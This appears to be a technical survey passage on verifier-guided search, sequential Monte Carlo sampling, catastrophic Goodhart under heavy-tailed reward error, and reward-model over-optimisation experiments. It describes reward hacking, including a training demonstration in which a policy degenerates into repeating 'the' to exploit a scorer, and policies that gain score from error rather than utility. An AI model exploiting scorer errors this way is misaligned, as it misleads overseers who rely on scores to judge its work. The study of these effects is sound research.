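Let V be the exact value of a partial text, meaning the average final score if the base model completes it. Suppose a search samples each next block with probability proportional to its base probability times V of the extended text. Each block's density ratio to the base model is then V after the block divided by V before it. The product of these ratios is s(y)/E₀[s], because the intermediate values cancel. The search therefore samples exactly from the ideal policy while extending only one text.

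If the final score is a pass/fail check, the ideal policy is the distribution of threshold search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling whole texts and sampling step by step can scale very differently. The ratio for each step may never exceed 2 while the ratio for a text of H steps reaches 2ᴴ. A sampler that works on whole texts needs time proportional to the whole-text ratio, but one that uses exact values at each step needs time proportional to H times the per-step ratio.

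This efficiency reduces safety because, with an exact value estimate, available compute no longer limits how far search can depart from the base model. Threshold search needs as many draws on average as its density-ratio cap, so an operator who can't draw a million samples can't use it to depart by a factor of a million. With an exact value estimate for the ten-step plan, about 40 draws are enough to depart that far.

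### How errors in a stepwise verifier accumulate

Nobody has exact values, so developers usually train a process verifier, also called a process reward model, to estimate them from the base model's completions. Rohatgi and colleagues give a small example of how the verifier's errors can build up. The base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the final check accepts any string without a c. The verifier's estimates are exact, except that they are too high by a fraction ε for every partial string ending in the letter a.

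The ideal policy picks a and b equally often, while the stepwise sampler picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 52.4% when ε is 0.1. Over 10,000 letters, the sampler writes about 5,240 a's and the ideal policy about 5,000. The standard deviation is only about 50, so the two distributions barely overlap. At 100 letters, the sampler is already about 105 times as likely as the ideal policy to produce the string of all a's. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for strings of H letters, the total variation distance between the two grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it reaches a constant.

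In their second example, the verifier's estimate is accurate for the earlier choices but ignores the most recent one. The final score rewards ones in a string of zeros and ones. The ideal policy writes a one 73% of the time, but the stepwise sampler gets no guidance about the current digit and writes ones half the time, like the base model. The verifier's estimates contain useful information about earlier choices, but the sampler cannot act on it.

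Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a different error, the Bellman error. They compare the verifier's estimate for a partial text with its average estimate one step later. The two would be equal if the estimates were exact. If the two estimates always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, the total variation distance between the stepwise sampler and the ideal policy after t steps is at most 2tε. For a text of T steps, this guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2T). At 1,000 steps, each estimate would have to be within 0.05% of the average estimate one step later.

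More computation can't fully make up for larger Bellman errors. Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns about the problem only by sampling from the base model and querying the verifier needs time at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) to get reasonably close to the ideal policy. This expression is about 200 million when ε = 0.1 and T = 300 steps, but stays below 2 for text of any length when ε = 1/T.

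Rohatgi and colleagues, by contrast, have an algorithm that tolerates a constant error at any length. The two results are compatible because they concern different errors. Rohatgi and colleagues limit how far each estimate is from the true value. A small Bellman error at every step can still leave a much larger error in the estimates, because discrepancies of a factor of 1 + ε can multiply to (1 + ε)ᵀ over T steps.

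A verifier can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. If its estimates are the exact values for a final score other than the intended one, its Bellman error is zero, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that its errors don't grow with length. But the search then samples from the ideal policy for the wrong score.

### Backtracking

Because a delayed verifier's evidence against a step arrives late, letting the search undo steps may help. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) reports a direct test, using texts that ended just before a trained language model had made a mistake. When the model continued from those points, it was right 33% of the time. Deleting the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting the last eight raised it to 79%. Many of the errors evidently began several tokens before the visible mistake.

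Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, makes backtracking random in a way that they can analyse. It walks randomly on the tree of possible texts. At each step, it stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a block or deletes the last one, choosing among the possible moves in proportion to their weights. The weight of adding a block is the block's base probability times the verifier's estimate for the longer text. The weight of deleting the last block is the verifier's estimate for the current text.

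In the long run, how often such a walk visits a point depends on the weights of the links at that point. A finished text has only one link, back to its parent, and that link's weight depends only on the final score. The walk's distribution over finished texts therefore converges to the ideal policy even if the estimates for partial texts are wrong; bad estimates only slow convergence. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final score is exact, the number of steps per run grows like H²(1 + ε)⁴ · ln(1/δ), where δ is the remaining total variation distance. A run may end at an unfinished text, so the algorithm may need on the order of H runs.

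This removes the drift caused by the stepwise verifier but leaves the departure from the base model that the final score requires. A harmful output that wrongly passes a pass/fail check still gains as much probability as it would under threshold search.

The guarantee also becomes less useful for safety when the estimates are accurate only on average. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that most outputs typical of the ideal policy are not much less likely under VGB. An operator can conclude that good outputs remain reachable, but can't conclude from this result that bad ones remain rare.

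Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small model to write balanced brackets and had it complete strings of a kind rare in training. They compared VGB with blockwise best-of-n and blockwise rejection sampling, using blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and 2 to 32 candidates. No setting of the other methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. In a second task, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB matched the ideal distribution of test-case lengths better than the stepwise sampler, with an average error of 70 against 92. VGB generally needed more computation than the other methods.

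### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces errors by growing many texts in parallel. It keeps N partial texts, known as particles, and extends each by one block from the base model. It weights each text by the ratio of its new value estimate to its old one, then draws N texts in proportion to the weights, so promising texts tend to be copied and poor ones tend to be dropped. Because one text can be copied N times at a single step, the tree argument caps the method's density ratio only at Nᵀ. Any stronger guarantee has to rest on the method's closeness to the ideal policy.

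Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound that distance. Let C be the largest density ratio of any single step under the ideal policy, and let χ²ₕ be the chi-squared divergence between the ideal distribution of partial texts at step h and the one that the verifier's estimates imply. The total variation distance from the ideal policy is then at most

√(C/N) · [H + √χ²₁ + … + √χ²_{H−1}]

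For the ten-step plan, C is 4. Even with exact values, the bound is 20/√N, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes 40,000 particles.

A guarantee of this kind limits a harm's probability to its probability under the ideal policy plus the total variation distance. A distance of 0.1, or even 0.001, is therefore useless for a one-in-a-million harm. By this formula, the search would need 4 × 10¹⁴ particles to reduce the distance to one in a million. In Zhu and Lu's bound for the same method, the number of particles N grows like 1/δ instead of 1/δ², but it also grows with the sixth power of the largest ratio between successive value estimates.

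Other algorithms make very small distances practical. Golowich and colleagues add an outer loop that sometimes rejects a whole run and starts again. If every value estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of particles grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Zhu and Lu use a Metropolis–Hastings correction, which generates a complete text, compares it with the current one, and decides at random whether to switch, using a probability that cancels the sampler's known bias. The number of repetitions also grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, except in a failure event that the operator can make as unlikely as desired. For rare harms, this difference in scaling matters more than average performance, because going from a distance of 0.01 to one in a billion multiplies the logarithm by only 4.5.

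Parallel texts don't entirely replace backtracking. Golowich and colleagues call a method myopic if it never uses later scores to decide which earlier texts to keep. They prove that the number of particles any myopic method needs grows at least like ln H/ln ln H, even if no step has a ratio above 2 and every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth. The methods they analyse need at least linear growth when the estimates are imperfect, and nobody yet knows where the true requirement lies between these rates. In one easy case, a single text sampled step by step would be enough, but standard sequential Monte Carlo needs on the order of √H particles even with exact values, because weighting the particles against each other makes them interfere.

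Golowich and colleagues tested the theory on a task where they could compute the ideal policy. They used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, took its outputs for one prompt as the target, and built 50 verifiers of varying accuracy. With 32 particles and texts of 64 tokens, sampling error increased with the divergence between the true and estimated distributions of partial texts, as the theory predicts.

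On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, by contrast, sequential Monte Carlo, again with 32 particles, was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority. Golowich and colleagues then took ten of the problems and varied how sharply the verifier distinguished good partial solutions from bad ones. Settings with a larger chi-squared divergence from the ideal distribution often gave more correct answers. They suspect that a sharper verifier eliminates wrong partial solutions more effectively but also discards some of the correct ones. Those losses don't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer, but a developer who tunes a search for accuracy may choose settings under which the guarantees about its distribution are weakest.

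## Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

A KL limit controls the average score only when the base model rarely produces extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when the scorer's error breaks that condition. They write the score as the sum of true utility and error,

S = V + X,

and suppose that X is heavy-tailed under the base model. Let F̄(x) be the probability that the base model produces an output with an error above x. The error is heavy-tailed if F̄(x) · exp(ax) grows without limit for every positive a, so that F̄ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Tails such as 1/x² and exp(−√x) qualify, and so does the lognormal distribution. Normal and exponential distributions do not.

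When the error in the score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, yet provide no more utility than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Raising an average at almost no KL divergence

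Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a single heavy-tailed quantity X with a finite mean μ under the base model. For any target and any positive KL limit, some distribution gives X a mean above the target and has a KL divergence from the base model below the limit.

The proof constructs the distribution. Choose a constant c and a large threshold t. Give the values above t a total probability of c/t, divided among them in proportion to their base probabilities, and scale down the values below t to make room. This moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from below t to above it. The values above t average more than t, and the values below it average at most μ, so

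new mean − μ ≥ [c/t − F̄(t)] · (t − μ)

Because the base mean is finite, t · F̄(t) tends to zero as t grows, and the right-hand side tends to c. The construction therefore raises the mean by at least about c.

The density ratio takes only two values, one above t and one below it, which makes the KL divergence easy to write down:

KL = (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))]

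For large t the second term is negative, and the first is at most (c/t) · ln[1/F̄(t)]. Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0, F̄(t) exceeds exp(−at) once t is large enough, so ln[1/F̄(t)] is less than at and the KL divergence is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence tends to zero as t grows, while the gain in the mean stays near c.

The outcome depends on the tail because each value above t requires about ln[1/F̄(t)] nats and adds about t to the total. With an exponential tail, these two quantities grow equally fast, so raising the mean by 1,000 in this way takes about 1,000 nats, whatever the threshold. With a heavy tail, t grows faster than ln[1/F̄(t)], so the same increase takes fewer nats as the threshold rises.

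### A power-law example

Suppose F̄(x) = 1/x² for x above 1, which gives a base mean of 2. With c = 1,000, the construction gives these results:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Density ratio above t | KL (nats) | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10⁷ | 1.5 | 2,002 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁹ | 0.020 | 2,002 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹¹ | 0.00024 | 2,002 |

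With a threshold of one million, the mean rises from 2 to about 2,000 for a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, a tenth of the divergence of best-of-2 sampling. Raising the threshold further makes the extreme outputs rarer and the KL divergence smaller, but does not change the mean.

A density-ratio cap rules this out, because the construction has to make some outputs a billion times as likely. X is never negative here, so a cap of 10 limits its mean to 10 times the base mean, or 20. The true maximum is 6.3, which the quantilizer with q = 0.1 attains. In general, a cap of K limits the mean in this example to 2√K, so reaching 2,000 would take a cap of at least one million. Best-of-1,000 raises the mean to about 56, although its KL divergence of 5.91 nats is 300 times that of the policy with a mean of 2,002.

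### From scores to texts

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers. Theorem 3 covers language models, which are distributions over texts generated one token at a time. It relies on the facts that adding a token to a text has only one possible result and that the score depends only on the finished text.

The proof multiplies the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and that of every other text by another, so the relative probabilities of texts with the same score don't change. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new and base distributions over texts equals the divergence between their distributions of scores. By Theorem 1, this divergence can be as small as we like. A policy can produce the new distribution by choosing each token with its conditional probability given the text so far. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed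 with a finite mean, then for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

In the power-law example, an operator could in principle build this policy from ordinary search by answering 999 of every 1,000 queries with a plain sample from the base model and the remaining one with a threshold search for a score above one million. Only one sample in a trillion passes that threshold, so the search would need a trillion draws on average, or a billion per query averaged over all queries. Sampling alone therefore can't reach such a policy in practice. Training might, because it can change the model's weights so that the extreme texts become easy to generate. A stepwise search with a good value estimate might too, because with accurate values the number of draws no longer depends on the density ratio.

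### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimization effort is wasted, not that it causes a disaster. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post that presents the same results, says the utility "is as bad as if we hadn't optimized at all".

Suppose that the utility V, unlike the error X, is light-tailed under the base model. A policy with a KL divergence near zero then has nearly the same average utility as the base model, but its average score can be as high as we like, so almost all of a large gain in score is error. The policy's average utility can't be much worse than the base model's either. At 0.02 nats, for example, the square-root bound keeps the average of a normally distributed utility within 0.2 standard deviations of its base value.

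Disasters become possible when harm is heavy-tailed under the base model. Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including cost. Suppose the cost of an output, in hours of an engineer's time, exceeds x with probability 1/x². The base model's average cost is then 2 hours per output, but some policy within 0.02 nats of it has an average cost of about 2,000 hours. No KL limit above zero bounds the expected cost, because a policy can shift a little probability to outputs above an arbitrarily high cost threshold. A density-ratio cap of 10 would keep the average at or below 20 hours, by the cost theorem for quantilizers. Whether a search moves towards the costly outputs depends on the scorer.

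A co-author of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also writes in the comments that "KL divergence basically does not restrict the expected value of anything heavy-tailed". The co-author adds that if utility and error are both heavy-tailed, almost any combination of the two is possible at a low KL divergence, including unlimited utility.

### Light-tailed errors

If a quantity is light-tailed, a KL limit bounds its mean (Theorem 2). This follows from the inequality behind the square-root bound, which limits β times the gain in the mean to the KL divergence plus a term that depends on β and the base model's tail. When the tail is light, this term is finite for some positive β, so dividing by β gives a finite limit on the gain. As the KL divergence goes to zero, we can choose smaller values of β. The tail term shrinks faster than β, so the possible gain also goes to zero. If X has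 an exponential tail and a base mean of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.21, compared with 2,000 or more for the power law.

Under stronger assumptions, Theorem 4 guarantees useful results, which a limit on the error alone does not. If error and utility are both light-tailed and are independent under the base model, and utility has no upper limit, then the average utility of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero.

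The best policy is again the exponentially tilted one. Because S = V + X, its factor exp(βS) equals exp(βV) · exp(βX), so if V and X are independent, the policy tilts utility exactly as it would if the score had no error. If V and X are also normal, the average utility rises by β times the variance of V and the average error by β times the variance of X, so each makes up a fixed share of the gain in score.

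Kwa and colleagues state the theorem for light tails in general, but this argument requires tails lighter than every exponential. Exponential tails are a borderline case. Suppose the error is exponential with mean 1 and the utility is exponential with mean 0.5. As β approaches 1, the average error, 1/(1 − β), grows without limit and so does the score, but the average utility, 1/(2 − β), only doubles to 1. For larger β, no optimal policy exists.

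### Ever stricter thresholds

The results so far depend on KL divergence, so they might be specific to that measure. Kwa and colleagues therefore also analyse threshold search, in which a program accepts only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t. They let t grow, so the pass rate keeps falling.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires V and X to be independent, V to have a finite mean, and V's tail to be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. It also requires X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Under these conditions, the average utility of the accepted outputs tends to the base model's average as t grows.

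The proof asks how an output could reach a score of t and divides the possible values of V into four ranges.

- V may be very negative, but this is rare to begin with and the error would have to be even larger than t to make up for it.
- V may be an ordinary value, with the error supplying nearly all of the score. The tail of X is so flat that an error of t − 1 is hardly more likely than an error of t + 1, so passing the threshold reveals almost nothing about V.
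- V and X may each supply a substantial part, which is much less likely than one extreme error.
- V may supply nearly all of the score, which is also much less likely because V has the lighter tail.

Almost all accepted outputs therefore have ordinary values of V, and their utilities follow the same distribution as under the base model.

For example, let utility be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error have the 1/x² tail from before.

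| Threshold | Pass rate | Density-ratio cap | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 6 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 97 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.02 |

Mild selection raises average utility by most of a standard deviation, and severe selection loses nearly all of that gain. A cap prevents the loss only by ruling out severe selection. However, average utility never falls below the base model's average of 0. This holds for any threshold search in which the utility V and the error X are independent, because an output with higher utility then has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold.

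Theorem 6 covers the light-tailed case. Suppose that the tail of the error X falls so fast that F̄(t + 1)/F̄(t) tends to zero, and that the utility V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper limit. The average utility of the accepted outputs then grows without limit as the threshold rises. An output with utility below some level c needs at least one more unit of error to pass than an output with utility above c + 1, and at a high threshold that extra unit is very unlikely. The share of accepted outputs with utility below c therefore tends to zero, whatever c is.

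Kwa and colleagues tested these predictions for best-of-n on simulated data. They drew utility from either a normal or a moderately heavy-tailed distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and drew independent errors from five distributions. Four had a standard deviation of 1, and the fifth, the Lévy distribution, has no finite mean or variance. They ran 100 trials for each value of n, up to 65,536.

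With normal errors, utility rose steadily with n. With lognormal errors and errors from two power laws, utility rose at first, then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, where the two tails were most alike, utility peaked only near the end of the range. With Lévy errors, utility never rose noticeably above zero. The density ratio for best-of-n is at most n in every case, but this does not bound the mean error when the base mean is infinite, as it is for Lévy errors.

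### When error depends on utility

Theorems 1 to 3 hold regardless of how error and utility are related. The reassuring results, Theorems 4 and 6, require them to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. They also warn that the obvious ways to weaken it make the theorems false.

The counterexample has a standard normal utility V. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero. The scorer is therefore unbiased at every level of utility, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet when the threshold t is very high, nearly all accepted outputs have V between −1 and 1, so their average utility can't grow without limit. This happens because the error has a standard deviation of 2 in that range and utility has a standard deviation of only 1, which makes an error near t far more likely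 than a utility near t.

The paper gives the limit of the average utility as 0, but it appears to be 1. Within the noisy range, outputs with higher utility need less error to pass, and because a normal tail falls steeply, this advantage dominates as t grows. The accepted outputs therefore concentrate near V = 1, and at t = 100 their average utility is about 0.96. The counterexample works with either value, because the average stays bounded while the score rises without bound.

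If the error is instead noisy only when V is between −2 and −1, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1, one standard deviation below the base model's average. A light-tailed, unbiased error can therefore make strong selection harmful when the scorer is least reliable about bad outputs. It seems natural for a reward model to fail this way if its training data contain few of the strange outputs that it overrates.

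El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They show that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. Catastrophic Goodhart, as used here, is the weak form.

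Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work out two cases. In one, utility and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold t rises,

E[V | S > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If utility has a larger variance than error, a + c is always positive and utility grows without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and utility among the accepted outputs falls to zero. They conclude that dependence between utility and error doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails.

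That conclusion depends on the condition about variances. If utility has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5 (a correlation of −0.75), the formula gives −0.25t, so every extra point of score lowers expected utility by a quarter of a point, without limit. This happens even though both distributions are normal rather than heavy-tailed, because the scorer's largest errors tend to fall on the worst outputs.

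In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and utility is exponential with mean 1. The lower an output's utility, the larger its error tends to be. For one choice of parameters, the error has exactly the 1/x² tail of the earlier example. The average utility of outputs accepted at threshold t then falls like 1/t², from 1 under the base model to about 0.0001 at t = 100. With independent errors, it would have returned to 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that within this family a lighter tail makes utility fall faster, because a given error then implies an even lower utility. The weight of the tail is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in utility unless we also know what kinds of outputs have large errors.

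### Limits between KL and a cap

Rényi limits of orders between 1 (KL divergence) and infinity (a cap) can also prevent the construction in Theorem 1, depending on the tail. For a non-negative X and an order α above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

E[X] ≤ (E₀[r^α])^(1/α) · (E₀[X^m])^(1/m), with m = α/(α − 1),

where r is the density ratio. A Rényi limit of order α bounds the first factor, so it bounds the mean of X whenever the base model's average of X^m is finite. A chi-squared limit, which corresponds to order 2, needs a finite average of X². The 1/x² tail narrowly fails this test, but an order of 3 is enough. A cap needs only a finite mean.

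Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, develop this idea for sub-Weibull scores, whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(x/k)^θ) for some scale k. The tail can be heavy in this sense when θ is below 1. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 to D keeps the gain in average score finite, with a bound that grows like D^(1/θ). The bound is loose for small D because it doesn't go to zero as D does. For best-of-n, it implies that the average score grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). If the tail is exp(−√x), best-of-1,000 raises the average from 2 to about 58, while a KL limit alone would allow an arbitrarily high average.

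These theorems bound the score but do not show that utility improves. They also assume sub-Weibull tails, which excludes power laws because a sub-Weibull tail eventually falls faster than any power of x.

Zhang and colleagues compared KL and Rényi penalties in training. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for true utility. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs. With these rewards and a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base model. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead, and in further runs that trained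 a policy to exploit a reward model's flaws.

All runs used the same penalty coefficient, but for any given policy the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a stricter penalty. Part of their stability may come from this strictness rather than from how the penalty treats large density ratios.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

True utility is unknown, so Kwa and colleagues could not measure the error's tail directly and measured the reward's tail instead. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because otherwise extreme errors and extreme utilities would have to cancel. They tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha.

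Kwa and colleagues gave each reward model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's rewards looked normally distributed. Starling's had heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier, a result they call ambiguous. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, a much more realistic base model, and these rewards looked approximately normal. They then applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls. The estimates should stabilize if the tail is a power law, but they did not for the Llama texts.

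Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about exp(−1,340). They then considered a policy that returns this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is 13.35 nats, but its average reward is only about 0.026 higher. (The signs in the paper's calculation are inconsistent. The gain is 0.019 if Llama's average reward is 0.33, as printed, and 0.026 if it is −0.33.) For the same KL divergence, a threshold search could accept one sample in 600,000 and raise the reward much more.

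Returning one text a small fraction of the time adds to the average reward in proportion to that text's reward, and adds to the KL divergence roughly in proportion to the negative log of its base probability. This suggests a practical test for catastrophic Goodhart with single texts, which is whether any text has a reward that is large compared with that negative log. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found has a reward of about 2 and a negative log probability of 1,340 nats. They did not search all possible sequences, so they can't rule out a text with a far higher ratio of reward to negative log probability.

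More recent work shows how easily tail estimates mislead. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for texts from four open language models. The tail index is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential or normal tail, and negative for a tail with a fixed end. Three false findings appeared along the way:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.
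- On the classifier's scale of probabilities from 0 to 1, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation that removes the upper and lower limits, the indices were between −0.18 and 0.
- At one of five thresholds for what counts as the tail, two models seemed to differ clearly. At the other four, they did not.

Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues used raw rewards, so the problem with bounded scores doesn't affect their measurements, and considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected results. But Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail distribution or check systematically how the fit changes with the threshold. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 1,570 values in each tail, or more than 31,000 texts per model if the tail is the top 5%. The 16,000 Llama texts provide 800 values in a tail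 of that size.

Even a perfect estimate showing a tail index of zero would rule out power laws but not catastrophic Goodhart. Normal tails have an index of zero, but so do lognormal and exp(−√x) tails, to which Theorem 1 applies.

Papers also define "heavy-tailed" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt and uses it to decide how cautiously to select. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. No bounded score is heavy-tailed in the sense of Theorem 1, so these estimates are not relevant to that theorem. Measuring each prompt separately is still a sensible precaution, because a pooled sample could hide a few prompts with extreme errors.

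### Whether training would find such policies

Theorems 1 and 3 establish that certain policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training finds them. If a developer maximises the average score minus a KL penalty and the score is heavy-tailed, the objective has no maximum. The policy could move towards zero KL divergence and no added utility. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which might allow utility to grow too.

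They consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in some common setups. Many developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the scorer, and how extreme those exploits are. At a fixed KL divergence, it can make the exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the exploits supply most of the average score, lowering quality reduces that score very little, so the policy lowers quality rather than exploiting less often.

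In a small demonstration, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and treated a reward model's score as true utility. They added a heavy-tailed error to this score, based on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses were mostly that word, and the combined score passed one billion. The error was artificial and the outcome depended on the training settings, so the experiment shows only that training can find such a policy when a suitable error exists.

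A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so strictly speaking its scores are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. A narrower range gives more protection. If all scores lie within a range of 100, the square-root bound limits the gain at 0.02 nats to 10. If the range is 20,000, the limit is 2,000 and the power-law example is almost fully possible.

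Developers can also bound the reward by clipping it, which would have prevented the result with "the". Clipping is harmless when extreme rewards are errors. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program's profits really are heavy-tailed, and clipping can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, so the program isn't trained to avoid the ruinous one more strongly.

A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that a policy can learn to produce extreme outputs only if some of them occur during training, where their enormous scores would stand out. The authors accepted the criticism and now say that detection could be "difficult" rather than "impossible". In the power-law example, one output in 1,000 scores above a million. Anyone who logs the scores would see this within a few thousand queries, but someone who only reads the outputs would find 999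 in 1,000 indistinguishable from the base model's. The authors remain concerned about future training methods that reinforce behaviour in ways people can't inspect.

If current reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of utility, Theorem 4 implies that more optimisation should keep helping. Yet experiments with reward models have repeatedly found that true quality eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on utility, since optimising for high error also gives policies features that people dislike. They add that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

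## Over-optimisation in experiments and selection rules that limit it

In experiments with reward models, average true quality usually rises at first as search grows stronger, then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this pattern. Later papers explain why it occurs and propose selection rules that either avoid the fall or choose n to stop before it.

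### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring true quality with human judges at every level of selection is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then selected responses by proxy score, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold scores of those responses.

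Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and set the base model's average gold score to zero. For best-of-n, the average gold score closely followed

gold score = d · (a − b·d)

The constant a is the initial rate of improvement, and b measures how fast over-optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and returns to the base model's level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and so four times the KL divergence. If the score peaks at n = 100 candidates, it returns to the base model's level at an n of about 5 million.

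Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d · (a − b·ln d) fitted better.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's labels barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

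Gao and colleagues used the KL formula to calculate how far best-of-n diverges from the base model. The formula overstates the divergence when outputs repeat. This doesn't change the value of n at which quality peaks, but if the base model often produces the same output, the peak occurs at a smaller true KL divergence than their curve shows.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that scored highest under the 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge" at n = 10, one about a tornado at n = 100 and one about a pothole at n = 30,000. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48, the tornado at −0.34 and the pothole at 0.55. The wrong answer about a pothole therefore outscored the right one, which shows that the gold score is also a proxy for human judgement. Gao and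 colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this second source of error.

If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, true quality would make up a fixed share of every gain in score, so such errors can't explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops helping.

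Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a limited measure of selection. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of improvement or decline. Adding a KL penalty during training did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

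### How much selection the training data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n up to 8,192 that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts.

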